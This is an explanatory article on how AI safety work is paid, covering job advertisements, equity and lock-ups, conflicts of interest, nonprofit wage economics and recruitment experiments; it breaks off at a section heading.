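# Pay, incentives and profit in AI safety work

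## Who is paid to reduce AI risk, and how

AI safety work is work done mainly to reduce severe harm from AI systems, whoever employs the worker. It includes testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, training models to act as their users intend, and building monitors that catch a system breaking its instructions. Capabilities work, by contrast, is done mainly to make AI systems more powerful or useful. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They hire people for both kinds of work, and many researchers could do either.

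Customers, investors, donors and taxpayers all pay for AI safety work, and people in the field disagree about how they should pay for it. Some worry that low pay keeps able people out, while others worry that high pay, especially in company shares, gives the people who assess AI risk a reason to rate it lower.

### Employers

Frontier AI companies employ safety staff alongside the people who build their models. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists work on keeping models honest once they outperform the people checking them, controlling systems that may behave adversarially, and assessing new models before release. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* advertises a job on a team that turns real failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) into training material and builds mechanisms to stop harmful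 actions.

Nonprofit research groups depend largely on donations and grants. One of them, FAR.AI, had more than 30 staff when it published *Research Scientist*. It does experimental research and also attacks other organisations' models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming). Outside evaluators test or review an AI company's models or safety claims without being part of that company. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* dates its first evaluations to informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022. These two kinds of employer overlap, since FAR.AI has tested models for OpenAI and METR does its own research.

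Governments employ safety researchers too. The UK's AI Security Institute dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the institute claims to be the largest and best-funded team in the world dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks, and to have direct lines to the Prime Minister's office.

Some companies earn their income by selling safety tools, such as software for testing or monitoring AI systems. Some individuals have no employer and live on a grant or stipend while they do research or retrain. FAR.AI makes such grants to technical researchers, and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, directs people looking for a fellowship to outside programmes, MATS and the Constellation Astra Fellowship.

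### The parts of a pay package

In an invented example, a safety researcher joins a frontier AI company that is still private, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The company offers her a salary of $400,000 a year and 20,000 shares as equity, which means shares, or rights to shares, that an employer gives as part of pay. The shares vest, or become hers, over four years, with 5,000 vesting at the end of each year. If she leaves after one year, she keeps 5,000 shares and forfeits the rest. Each share is worth about $25 at the time of the offer, so her pay is about $525,000 a year on paper, including $125,000 in shares.

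After two years she owns 10,000 shares but has nowhere to sell them. The company then arranges a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from existing holders at a set price. She sells 2,000 shares at $30 each and receives $60,000. Some months later the company lists on a stock exchange at $80 a share. At that price, her 8,000 remaining vested shares are worth $640,000, and the 10,000 still to vest are worth another $800,000.

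She cannot yet turn most of this into cash because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a listing. Suppose the lock-up lets her sell 10% of her vested shares on the first day and another 35% once the company publishes its annual results. She can sell 800 shares immediately for $64,000, but she has to wait to sell another 2,800, however much the price changes in the meantime.

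She has not had a raise, but the shares that vest each year are now worth $400,000 instead of $125,000, so equity makes up half of her annual pay, up from about a quarter. If her unvested shares are counted, every $10 change in the share price changes her paper wealth by $180,000 before tax.

The example closely resembles Anthropic's case. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company completed a tender offer at about $25.91 a share in April 2026. It went public that November at $83, with a lock-up in similar stages. Once the first two windows close, most staff may sell only under a plan set at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50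 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November. A fall of that size would reduce the value of the researcher's 18,000 shares by about $418,000, more than her salary for the year.

Many employees hold options rather than shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so it is worth roughly the share's current value minus that price. By this measure, IBTimes UK put the total value of Anthropic's outstanding options at $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, with an average exercise price of $2.89. About half of that value was in options that had already vested. The total does not show how the options are divided among individuals or how much of the value belongs to safety staff.

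### What employers offered in 2026

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on pay, although they show what employers offer rather than what people earn. The table compares research and engineering roles at four kinds of employer. It draws on the advertisements already mentioned, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer*, and two from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Research Scientist, AISI* and *Research Scientist*. Dollar equivalents for the British posts use a rate of $1.33 to the pound.

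| Employer | Role | Advertised salary | Equity on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| METR | Evaluation staff | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | No |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 | No |
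| AI Security Institute | Research scientist | £85,000–£135,000 (about $113,000–$180,000) | No |
| AI Security Institute | Research scientist, another post | £65,000–£75,000 (about $86,000–$100,000) | No |

Anthropic posted its advertisement in March 2026. FAR.AI's advertisements are undated, but they mention tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they date from then or later.

On salary alone, METR has recently begun to match the frontier AI companies, and it does so deliberately. In *Careers*, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". It advertised $158,000 to $276,000 in April 2025. By March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed $250,000 to $450,000, with much more for exceptional candidates, and by June METR's *Member of Technical Staff* listed about $286,000 to $503,000. That is a rise of about 80% in fourteen months, although the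 posts may not be identical.

The most that FAR.AI, the other nonprofit, or the government's AI Security Institute offered in these advertisements is less than the least that OpenAI or Anthropic offered. A pay discount is the gap between what a worker could earn elsewhere and what they accept for safety work. For a research scientist at the top of FAR.AI's range who could have had the bottom of Anthropic's, it is $160,000 a year. Equity widens the gap, as do the performance bonuses for eligible staff advertised in OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* (2026). Some of the difference reflects seniority and location, since FAR.AI hires remotely around the world and the institute hires in London. The institute's main range is generous by the standards of British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 in September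 2026 for a post in AI and cyber-security research, which is related to safety work but not the same.

### How many people do this work

No frontier AI company publishes a count of its safety staff. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count them in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). The column reported 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

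The companies had declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages to find people doing safety-related tasks. It counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). It must also have missed staff who disclose little about their jobs online.

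OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but again gave no figures of their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic argued that safety is part of all its key teams' work, and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people at the company "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

The objection has some force, because the count depends heavily on whether it includes an engineer who spends a third of her week on safeguards. Independent counts have the same problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a tally of the whole field, relies on a guess about what fraction of the staff at non-technical organisations worked on AI safety, and a reader objected that it covered Google DeepMind but left out the other frontier companies. Even if Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, though, the share would be only about 10%.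 The companies could settle the matter by publishing a number and a definition. Until one of them does, it seems reasonable to treat 373 as a rough figure that is probably too low, and to conclude that safety staff are a small minority at these companies.

### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. The researcher in the pay example has one because she holds shares in her company. Suppose the company asks her whether a new model is safe enough to release, and she expects a delay to lower the share price by $5. Recommending the delay would cost her $90,000 on paper.

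Actual bias occurs only if the shares change her judgement, for instance if she reads an ambiguous test result more kindly than she would have without them. She may be unaware of it. Corruption requires knowledge and an exchange, as when a manager promises her more shares if she leaves the worst result out of her report, and she agrees.

Conflicts of interest, bias and corruption each require different evidence. A person's contract and job description are enough to establish a conflict of interest. Bias rarely shows in a single decision, so detecting it usually means comparing many judgements by people with and without the interest. Proving corruption requires showing what the person knew and agreed to. Pointing out a conflict of interest is therefore not an accusation of dishonesty, and a person's sincerity does not remove the conflict.

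Conflicts of interest can also arise without shares. Salaried staff have an interest in keeping their jobs. An evaluator with no equity may hesitate to publish a finding that could lose it access to the next model. A charity whose donors give because they fear AI has an interest in results that sustain that fear, and a government institute answers to ministers who may want AI companies to invest in the country.

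### How much, in what form, and from whom

Arguments about pay in this field often fail to distinguish how much people are paid, in what form, and by whom. METR and OpenAI advertise similar salaries, but the payers differ, and so does the form of pay, because METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to give its staff. Paying evaluators in cash would change the form of their pay but not necessarily the amount. If a government took over a nonprofit's funding and kept salaries the same, only the payer would change.

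The amount of pay affects who can afford to do the work and what they give up for it. The form of pay determines what a worker gains or loses when a risk is judged to be high or low. The source matters because whoever provides the money can usually withdraw it. These issues are separate, so a person might think that safety researchers deserve $500,000 a year but that none of it should be in shares of the company whose models they assess.

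### Why safety work may be a special case

Most employers and workers settle pay between themselves, and outsiders see no reason to comment. There are three reasons to treat AI safety work differently, some stronger than others.

Most of the benefits of safety work go to people who do not pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and lowers by one in 100,000 the chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected benefit to the world is $100 million, five times the cost. But a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what investors thought Anthropic was worth at its listing, can lose no more than its own value. Its expected saving is therefore at most $15 million, less than the measure costs. A company that considers only its own finances will buy too little safety work and offer too little for it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*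 reports that Anthropic itself told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

This argument does not cover all safety work, because customers will pay for models that do not leak their data or delete their files. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances. The shortfall should be largest for work on rare and very large harms.

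The quality of safety work is also hard to observe. A capabilities researcher can point to a higher test score or new revenue. A safety researcher who reports that a model shows no dangerous behaviour may have looked carefully or carelessly, and the report reads the same either way. If no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the work prevented one. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic described the decision to release a model as a regular judgement call and said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. Some safety results are easier to check. When FAR.AI finds a way around a model's safeguards, anyone with access can check whether the attack works, though it is much harder to verify that no such attack exists.

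Finally, safety findings can cost the employer money, since discovering a dangerous capability may delay a product or bring in a regulator. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a safety job concerning AI systems that help build their successors, in which overstating the risk would alarm investors months before a stock market listing and understating it would defeat the purpose of the job.

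A few other professions resemble AI safety work. Drug companies employ staff to look for side effects, and firms pay the auditors who examine their accounts. Auditing protects investors who do not pay the fee directly, its quality is hard to judge from outside, and its findings can hurt the client. Safety work is therefore more like auditing than like ordinary software engineering, and evidence from other professions that changed how they paid people is relevant. The analogy is weakest on the size of the possible harm, since a failed audit can ruin a company's shareholders, while the accidents that Anthropic described to its investors would harm people who never bought a share.

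## How much safety work should pay

People in the field disagree about whether safety work should pay the market rate, less, or more. The market rate is what a person could earn in the best comparable job open to them. For a researcher with strong machine-learning skills, that job is often at a frontier AI company. Much of the disagreement is about how people respond to pay, which economists have studied in other nonprofit work since the 1980s.

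### Why some people accept less

Two jobs that need the same skills can pay differently because one is more dangerous, more tedious or less worthwhile. Economists call the difference a compensating wage differential. Night shifts, for example, usually pay more than day shifts because most people dislike working at night. Likewise, a job that people find worthwhile can pay less and still attract them. Economists call it labour donation when nonprofit staff accept lower wages because they care about the organisation's work.

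How far below market pay an employer can go depends on what the last person it needs to hire will accept. Suppose a nonprofit wants to hire ten engineers. Engineers can earn $300,000 elsewhere, but twelve care enough about the nonprofit's mission to work for $200,000, so it can fill every post at that salary. If it grows and needs fifteen, the last three will cost $300,000 each. If everyone in the same job gets the same pay, the twelve committed engineers will then earn $300,000 too, although they would have worked for less.

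Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston (2017) set out this reasoning in *Nonprofit Wages* and describe a test of it by Jones using US census data from 2000. Jones found that nonprofit staff earned less where nonprofits provided a small share of the jobs in an industry and area, but not where they provided a large share. Ghatak and Mueller reach a related result with a theoretical model in *Thanks for Nothing?*. In the model, managers gain from running a nonprofit when motivated workers outnumber the jobs for them, but if firms have to compete for those workers, for-profit firms drive the nonprofits out.

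Estimates of the actual nonprofit pay discount have shrunk as the data have improved. Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, estimated that managers and professionals in US nonprofits earned about 20% less than their for-profit counterparts, and clerical and sales staff about 5% less. Preston warned that the gap might exist because less able workers choose nonprofits. The survey data also did not record who owned the employer, so Preston had to treat everyone in a mostly nonprofit industry as a nonprofit worker.

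*Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential* (Leete, 2001) used 1990 census data to compare the pay of 4.1 million private-sector employees. Among people in similar occupations and industries, nonprofit workers earned the same on average as for-profit workers, or slightly more. Some fields still had large gaps, in both directions. This does not quite refute labour donation, the idea that people accept low pay because they care about a cause. If nearly all the jobs in that cause are at nonprofits, a comparison within the industry will miss the donation.

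*Is Compassion a Good Career Move* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) avoided part of this problem by following the same people from job to job in Florida's tax records from 2003 to 2012. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average, but about 80% of that gap came from differences between the workers. Moving to a nonprofit lowered the average person's earnings by only about 1%. The drop was about 10% for people near the top of the earnings distribution and about 13% for people in legal aid, while childcare workers earned 5% more at nonprofits. The records don't include working hours, so some of these people may have accepted lower pay for an easier job.

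Temple University's *Do nonprofit CEOs donate labor* (2025) reports a study of 119,167 US nonprofits by Balsam, Mao and colleagues. When a state raised its minimum wage, which pushes up a nonprofit's costs, chief executives' cash pay fell by 2.9% relative to pay in states without a rise. The researchers found no such effect at for-profit companies. They call this rigorous evidence of labour donation, but a board short of money could also have imposed the cuts. For-profit companies can also raise prices instead of cutting pay.

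Safety researchers are probably most like the high earners and legal aid staff in the Florida study, who gave up 10% to 13% in pay. Some gaps in AI safety are much larger. The FAR.AI research scientist's discount of $160,000 is 46% of the salary she could have earned at Anthropic, although commitment may explain only part of it. The wider market also matters. Johnston and Johnston found that working for a nonprofit lowered pay by 6.5% in 2005 but raised it by 2% to 3% by 2009, after the recession hit. AI companies in 2026 are in a boom, so a discount that a researcher could accept in a quiet market may be too large.

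### What a higher salary has to achieve

An organisation with $3 million a year for salaries can hire 20 people at $150,000, or fewer than seven at $450,000. The higher salary gets more work done only if the average hire does more than three times as much. On any fixed budget, a raise is worthwhile only if it increases the average person's output by a larger percentage than their pay.

A threefold difference between researchers is quite possible, but the higher salary has to be what attracts the better ones. If the best seven of the 20 would have come for $150,000, the organisation is paying three times as much for the same people.

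The threshold falls once other costs are included. Researchers also need computing power, office space and supervision. If these cost $150,000 per person, the same $3 million supports ten people at the lower salary or five at the higher one, so the better-paid hires need to do only twice as much each. For a team that spends heavily on computing, salaries may be a minor part of the decision. An organisation may also be short of supervisors rather than money. If it can manage only six researchers whatever it pays them, it has to decide whether the better researchers it could hire at $450,000 instead of $150,000 are worth another $1.8 million in total.

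The calculation is also based on the assumption that output adds up across people. This is reasonable for red-teaming, where twenty people trying different attacks will probably find more weaknesses than seven, but less so for a hard conceptual problem that most of the twenty could not solve.

### Paying the market rate

The case for paying the market rate depends on three assumptions: the organisation can raise the money, it is shorter of able people than of funds, and some of those people would work for the market rate but not for less. If all three are true, the organisation loses more by leaving a post empty than it saves on the salary.

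A software engineer argued for higher pay at organisations that already had plenty of money in *Considerations on Compensation*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. Someone who agrees with such an organisation's aims may still turn down a job there because they want children, a house near the office, or savings in case the work stops making sense. They may also find it harder to return to industry later, since years at a small nonprofit often count for little on an engineer's CV. The engineer argued that an organisation in a hurry should want a queue of qualified applicants, and that it is unlikely to get one by making offers that are barely the best a candidate has.

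METR's reason for paying company-level salaries is more specific to safety work. In an appeal for donations, METR says it has to assess AI companies' arguments about the safety of their models. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models, so METR wants to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. It calls hiring the central constraint on its research and says fundraising limits hiring to some degree as company pay rises sharply.

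Even METR matches only salary, not shares. Without shares, the researcher in the earlier example would have given up almost a quarter of her pay at first, and about half once the share price rose. METR says its benefits include a full match of retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, but its benefits close only a little of that gap.

The main difficulty with paying the market rate is that the organisation may also have to pay it to people who would have come for less. Suppose an organisation has ten staff at $150,000 and wants an eleventh who will not come for less than $250,000. Hiring her costs $250,000 if only she is paid that rate, but $1.25 million if the organisation raises everyone else to match, which is enough to hire eight people at the old salary. It can avoid this by paying her more than her colleagues, but they may resent it when they find out.

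One commenter on *Considerations on Compensation* had repeatedly turned down Google and Facebook for jobs that paid about half as much, and did not think the lower-paying employers were underpaying. Another pointed out that salaries are easier to raise than to lower, which favours starting low. The engineer replied that these organisations were hiring from a small pool of people who already shared their aims, perhaps a low five-digit number of engineers in the United States, and that each extra month of searching had a downside. An organisation can settle some of this for itself by tracking how many of its preferred candidates decline over pay.

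### Paying less than the market rate

Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs LessWrong, chose to pay less than industry. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka (2021) announced a policy of paying "competitive with industry salary minus 30%", with salaries expected to start at $150,000. Under this policy, an engineer who could earn $450,000 elsewhere would get $315,000.

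People who defend lower pay for safety work assume that workers want the mission to succeed for its own sake, that enough good people will therefore accept less, and that the employer can put the savings to better use. Some add that a willingness to accept less is evidence of commitment. Such evidence matters more in safety work than in most jobs, because an employer who cannot easily check the quality of the work has to rely on the workers' motives.

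One participant in the discussion defended the policy as fair by comparing it to paying a neighbour to plant a hedge. You both want a hedge between your gardens, and your neighbour is a landscaper who charges $100 an hour. Since she wants the hedge too, it seems fair to pay her less than her usual rate. Another participant replied that if the hedge also benefits many other people, there is no reason for the landscaper to bear so much of the cost. Everyone who wants it could contribute to paying her full rate, and she could decide whether to give some of it back. That reply seems right for safety work, which benefits almost everyone. It defeats the claim that a discount is fair, but an organisation could still argue that a discount lets it do more with its donors' money.

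Much of the argument also depended on what "competitive" meant. Thirty per cent less than an average programmer's wage would be a poor offer to someone with unusual skills. Habryka said the starting point was roughly the highest offer a person could get, apart from extreme cases such as founding a company worth billions. The highest offer often comes with conditions that people dislike, so part of the 30% may be no real loss to the worker. Under this policy, two people doing the same job can also earn different amounts because one has a better offer elsewhere.

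Low pay can select for private wealth as well as commitment. AIM, a charity that helps people found other charities and does not specialise in AI, concluded in 2026 that its own low pay did this. It found that it had lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a salary gap of about £5,000 a year. In a staff survey, 47% said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work.

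AIM asked each employee to name the salary they needed for a modest life, within a range of £40,000 to £90,000 in London, rather than switching to market rates. It does not negotiate or question their choices. The average salary rose by about £10,000, and requests were well below the ceiling. AIM cautions that people with higher needs were less likely to have joined under the old policy, so future staff may ask for more. Needs-based pay keeps salaries restrained while reducing the advantage of having family money. An employer using it would still lose a researcher who needs £60,000 but prefers a job that pays £300,000.

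### Paying more than the market rate

One argument for paying a premium is that safety work is worth more to the world than to any employer. If a researcher's work is worth $5 million a year to other people, a donor can pay her well above the market rate and still get good value. A premium may also draw people out of capabilities work, which is a further benefit in the eyes of those who think that work is moving too fast. Where speed matters, paying more can shorten the search for staff.

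Some apparent premiums only make up for later losses. Suppose an engineer spends three years at a safety nonprofit and then, for the next five years, earns $50,000 a year less than she otherwise would have. She loses $250,000, so to break even she would need about $83,000 a year above her old salary while at the nonprofit.

Paying a premium works badly when few people can do the job and every employer is bidding for them. In the short run, higher pay moves researchers between employers and transfers donors' money to them without increasing their number. AI companies are richer than any nonprofit and can usually raise their offers in response.

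OpenAI's early history is an example of this bidding, although the company, then a nonprofit, was hiring mainly for capabilities work. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains its founders' messages about pay. On 8 December 2015, Elon Musk admitted in a draft announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". Three days later, Sam Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team and proposed raising everyone's pay. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers.

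The mission still mattered to recruits. Greg Brockman noted in February 2016 that Facebook's research lab had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of OpenAI's founding team, about $1.25 million a year. But Brockman also worried about losing candidates who would have to take large pay cuts, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher."

By the end of the year, at least some staff were no longer on low pay. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports from OpenAI's 2016 tax filing that one top researcher received more than $1.9 million. Ian Goodfellow received more than $800,000 for part of a year. Brockman had put Goodfellow's annual pay at Google at $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI spent $11 million that year, more than $7 million of it on salaries and benefits. As a nonprofit with wealthy backers, it had matched or beaten Google's pay for at least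 one researcher, which few safety organisations could do today.

### When a pay cut is as good as a donation

Some people in the field argue that a researcher who accepts $150,000 less to do safety work does as much good as if she had donated $150,000. This is true if the employer would otherwise have paid the full market rate, either to her or to someone equally good, and spends what it saves on equally useful work, but these conditions often don't hold.

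Suppose a researcher turns down $450,000 at a company and takes $300,000 at a nonprofit. If the nonprofit would have paid her up to $350,000, it saves $50,000. If $300,000 was the most it would pay, it saves nothing. Her work there may still be extremely valuable, but its value has no particular connection to the $150,000 she gave up.

It also matters who would have taken the job instead. If an equally good candidate was willing to do it for $300,000, the nonprofit gains nothing from her choice. If the next candidate would have done work worth $100,000 less a year, the nonprofit gains $100,000 a year, regardless of how much she gave up.

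Taking the pay cut can be better than donating when donations don't get full tax relief. Suppose she would pay 40% tax on the last $150,000 of her income. Giving up that $150,000 in salary costs her $90,000 in spending money. If she took the company job, donating $150,000 with full tax relief would also cost her $90,000. Without tax relief, she could donate only $90,000 for the same cost.

Taking lower pay is least like donating when the employer is a company. A safety researcher who accepts less at OpenAI or Anthropic leaves the company more money to use as it chooses, possibly for capabilities work or returns to shareholders. A donor, however, can choose where the money goes and change her mind next year.

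A nonprofit job can also let a worker help a cause directly and contribute unpaid effort, which she can't do by donating. *Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) models her choice between such a job and a better-paid one that allows larger donations. Someone who is unusually good at safety research may therefore do good worth far more than the pay she gives up, while someone who is easily replaced may do more by taking the company job and donating.

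### What governments and charities are allowed to pay

Public employers have less freedom to choose between these positions because they have to work within civil service pay limits. The UK's AI Security Institute gets around these limits by adding an allowance to an ordinary government salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, places the role outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data jobs. The top level has a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that the allowance is part of normal pay and that staff can spend it however they like.

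The allowance does not count towards the pension. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, about £21,600 a year at the top level. The same percentage of the £145,000 total would be about £42,000. That total, about $193,000, is also well below the minimum METR offers its evaluation staff. The institute makes up for some of the difference with early access to unreleased models and freedom from product deadlines.

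US charities also face a legal limit on pay, although a looser one. Johnston and Johnston explain that if the tax authorities judge a manager's pay unreasonable, the manager must repay the excess with interest and pay a 25% tax on it, and the board members who approved it face a fine. Pay counts as reasonable if similar organisations would pay as much for similar work. Hirsch and colleagues note that the limit applies mainly to people central to running the charity. It is therefore a greater obstacle to paying a director far above the market rate than to paying a researcher the market rate.

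### The case against very high pay

The highest offers in AI far exceed the salaries discussed so far. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) notes that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, enough to employ more than 400 people at $150,000 a year.

Sanders and Schneier argue that such offers rest on a mistaken belief in the lone genius. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger teams had more impact, and they credit advances such as the detection of gravitational waves to institutions that outlast any individual. They worry that high company pay draws researchers out of universities, leaving fewer people to criticise the companies independently. They want universities to raise pay for students and junior researchers, limit pay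 growth for prominent professors, and compete by offering intellectual freedom and public purpose.

The concern about independent criticism applies directly to safety work, because someone has to check the companies' claims. But METR draws the opposite conclusion from it. If the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies, an outside organisation may have to pay company salaries to hire any of them. Limiting pay at universities and nonprofits would not stop Meta from making its offers.

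The evidence on teams is also weaker than it looks, because a large team may do better simply by having more money and equipment, or because good researchers attract collaborators. Even if teams do the most important work, one person can make a large difference to a team. The evidence does count against spending an entire budget on one star researcher, but almost nobody in safety work proposes that.

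Non-financial rewards can partly make up for lower pay. Sanders and Schneier report that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. A researcher who could earn $450,000 might accept $360,000 for the freedom to publish. That would help METR recruit her, since it already pays at that level, but would not be enough to bring her to FAR.AI or the AI Security Institute.

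### Whether companies known for safety pay less

If people accept lower pay to work on something they believe in, a company known for caring about safety should be able to pay less than its rivals. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for this than OpenAI, yet its advertised salaries for alignment researchers are no lower. Some people in the field infer from this that safety matters little to most of Anthropic's staff.

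Similar salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI don't show that Anthropic's employees would refuse to work for less, because pay depends on what it takes to hire the last person a company needs. Anthropic may have many employees who would work for half as much, but if it also needs people who would be just as happy at OpenAI, and it pays similar staff similarly, everyone gets the higher rate. OpenAI hires safety researchers too, so a committed researcher can often get offers from both companies and use each to raise the other. If Anthropic insists on people who care about safety, it may also have a smaller pool to choose from, which would push its pay up. Advertised salaries also leave out equity, so total pay may differ considerably even when salaries are similar.

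Equal pay means that taking a job at Anthropic, or a safety job at OpenAI, is not in itself evidence of financial sacrifice. A researcher at FAR.AI who turned down a real offer from either company has given stronger evidence of commitment, provided she did not refuse it for an unrelated reason, such as wanting to work from home. To judge the commitment of the companies' own staff, we would need to know what other offers they had turned down and how many would stay if their pay fell.

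## How pay affects who enters the field

Pay can change how committed a safety organisation's staff are in two ways that people often confuse. Selection is the effect of pay on who applies for a job and who accepts it. Crowding out happens when introducing or changing payment weakens a person's moral or intrinsic motive. Suppose a safety nonprofit doubles its salaries and finds its staff less devoted a year later. The cause is selection if the new recruits care less than the existing staff, and crowding out if the existing staff care less than they used to.

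An employer can counter pay's effect on who applies by choosing more carefully among applicants, but careful hiring does nothing about people whose motives change after they arrive.

### Low pay as a screen

*The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (Handy and Katz, 1998) argues that nonprofits can gain by paying their managers less. Donors cannot easily check how a manager uses their money, so they need managers they can trust. A low salary puts off people who mainly want money, and those who accept it show that they value the cause.

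The argument works only if committed people will accept lower pay than others, and if the employer has no cheaper way to identify them, such as interviews or references. The low salary must also not drive away too many able people. This last condition is the most doubtful in AI safety, where an able researcher may have to give up several hundred thousand dollars a year.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how workers who care about different missions match with organisations. A worker who shares her employer's mission works hard without a bonus, while one who doesn't needs a bonus to work as hard. Employers therefore spend less on incentives when workers join organisations whose missions they share. A researcher who believes in independent testing might need little or no bonus at METR, but a large one to put the same effort into a company's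 product safeguards. An organisation can benefit from matching without paying low salaries, provided candidates can tell what its mission is.

### Three experiments on recruitment

Economists have tested these ideas by randomly varying job advertisements. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) studied a Mexican government drive to hire 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. The government advertised 5,000 pesos a month at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from a research network that runs such trials, reports that 2,254 people applied. They took a three-hour exam on intelligence, personality and commitment to public service.

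Applicants at the higher-wage sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, a small difference, but the opposite of what Handy and Katz would predict. The higher wage raised the share of people who accepted an offer from 43% to 58%. Every extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points among people offered the lower wage, but distance had no effect among those offered the higher wage.

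The Mexican study did not follow the recruits after they started work. It also measured motivation with a hiring exam, in which applicants had a reason to sound public-spirited.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits into work. In 2010 Zambia's government wanted two community health assistants, a new post, in each of 167 rural communities. Recruitment posters in half of the 48 districts offered a chance to serve the community, while those in the other half offered a career that could lead to nursing and other better-paid medical jobs. None of the posters mentioned a salary, so the experiment tested the appeal of career prospects rather than pay itself.

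The researchers wanted to measure selection alone, so they gave all recruits the same information about careers after hiring them. To check that this had worked, they asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards describing the benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others did. After the year's training, the two groups gave similar answers.

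The average applicant in the career districts was more able but less prosocial, meaning less concerned with helping others. But the most able applicants were just as prosocial as those in the other districts, and hiring panels chose mostly from them. Ashraf and colleagues argue that able people can usually earn more elsewhere, so those who apply for a modestly paid health post probably care about the work. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower than in the other districts.

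In Uganda, however, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that the prospect of more money discouraged committed people from applying. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as health promoters to give health advice and checks in their own villages. They received no salary but could earn money by selling goods such as soap and salt. Earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could advertise different figures without lying. Across 315 villages, some leaflets gave the maximum that BRAC's health promoters earned in a month (200,000 shillings), some the average (30,000) and some the minimum (7,000). *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015) gives an earlier and fuller account.

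The leaflets that gave the maximum pay attracted more applicants than those that gave the minimum. Women who had never volunteered in health work were three times as likely to apply, while women who had were 36% less likely. Compared with recruits who had seen the minimum, those who had seen the maximum gave 55% less when all 301 recruits could donate privately to a public health charity, and were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out within two years. Some probably left out of disappointment, because the job paid no more than it did in the other villages, but weaker social motives accounted for about 40% of the gap in dropout rates. Recruits with stronger social motives also visited more households.

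### Why the results differ

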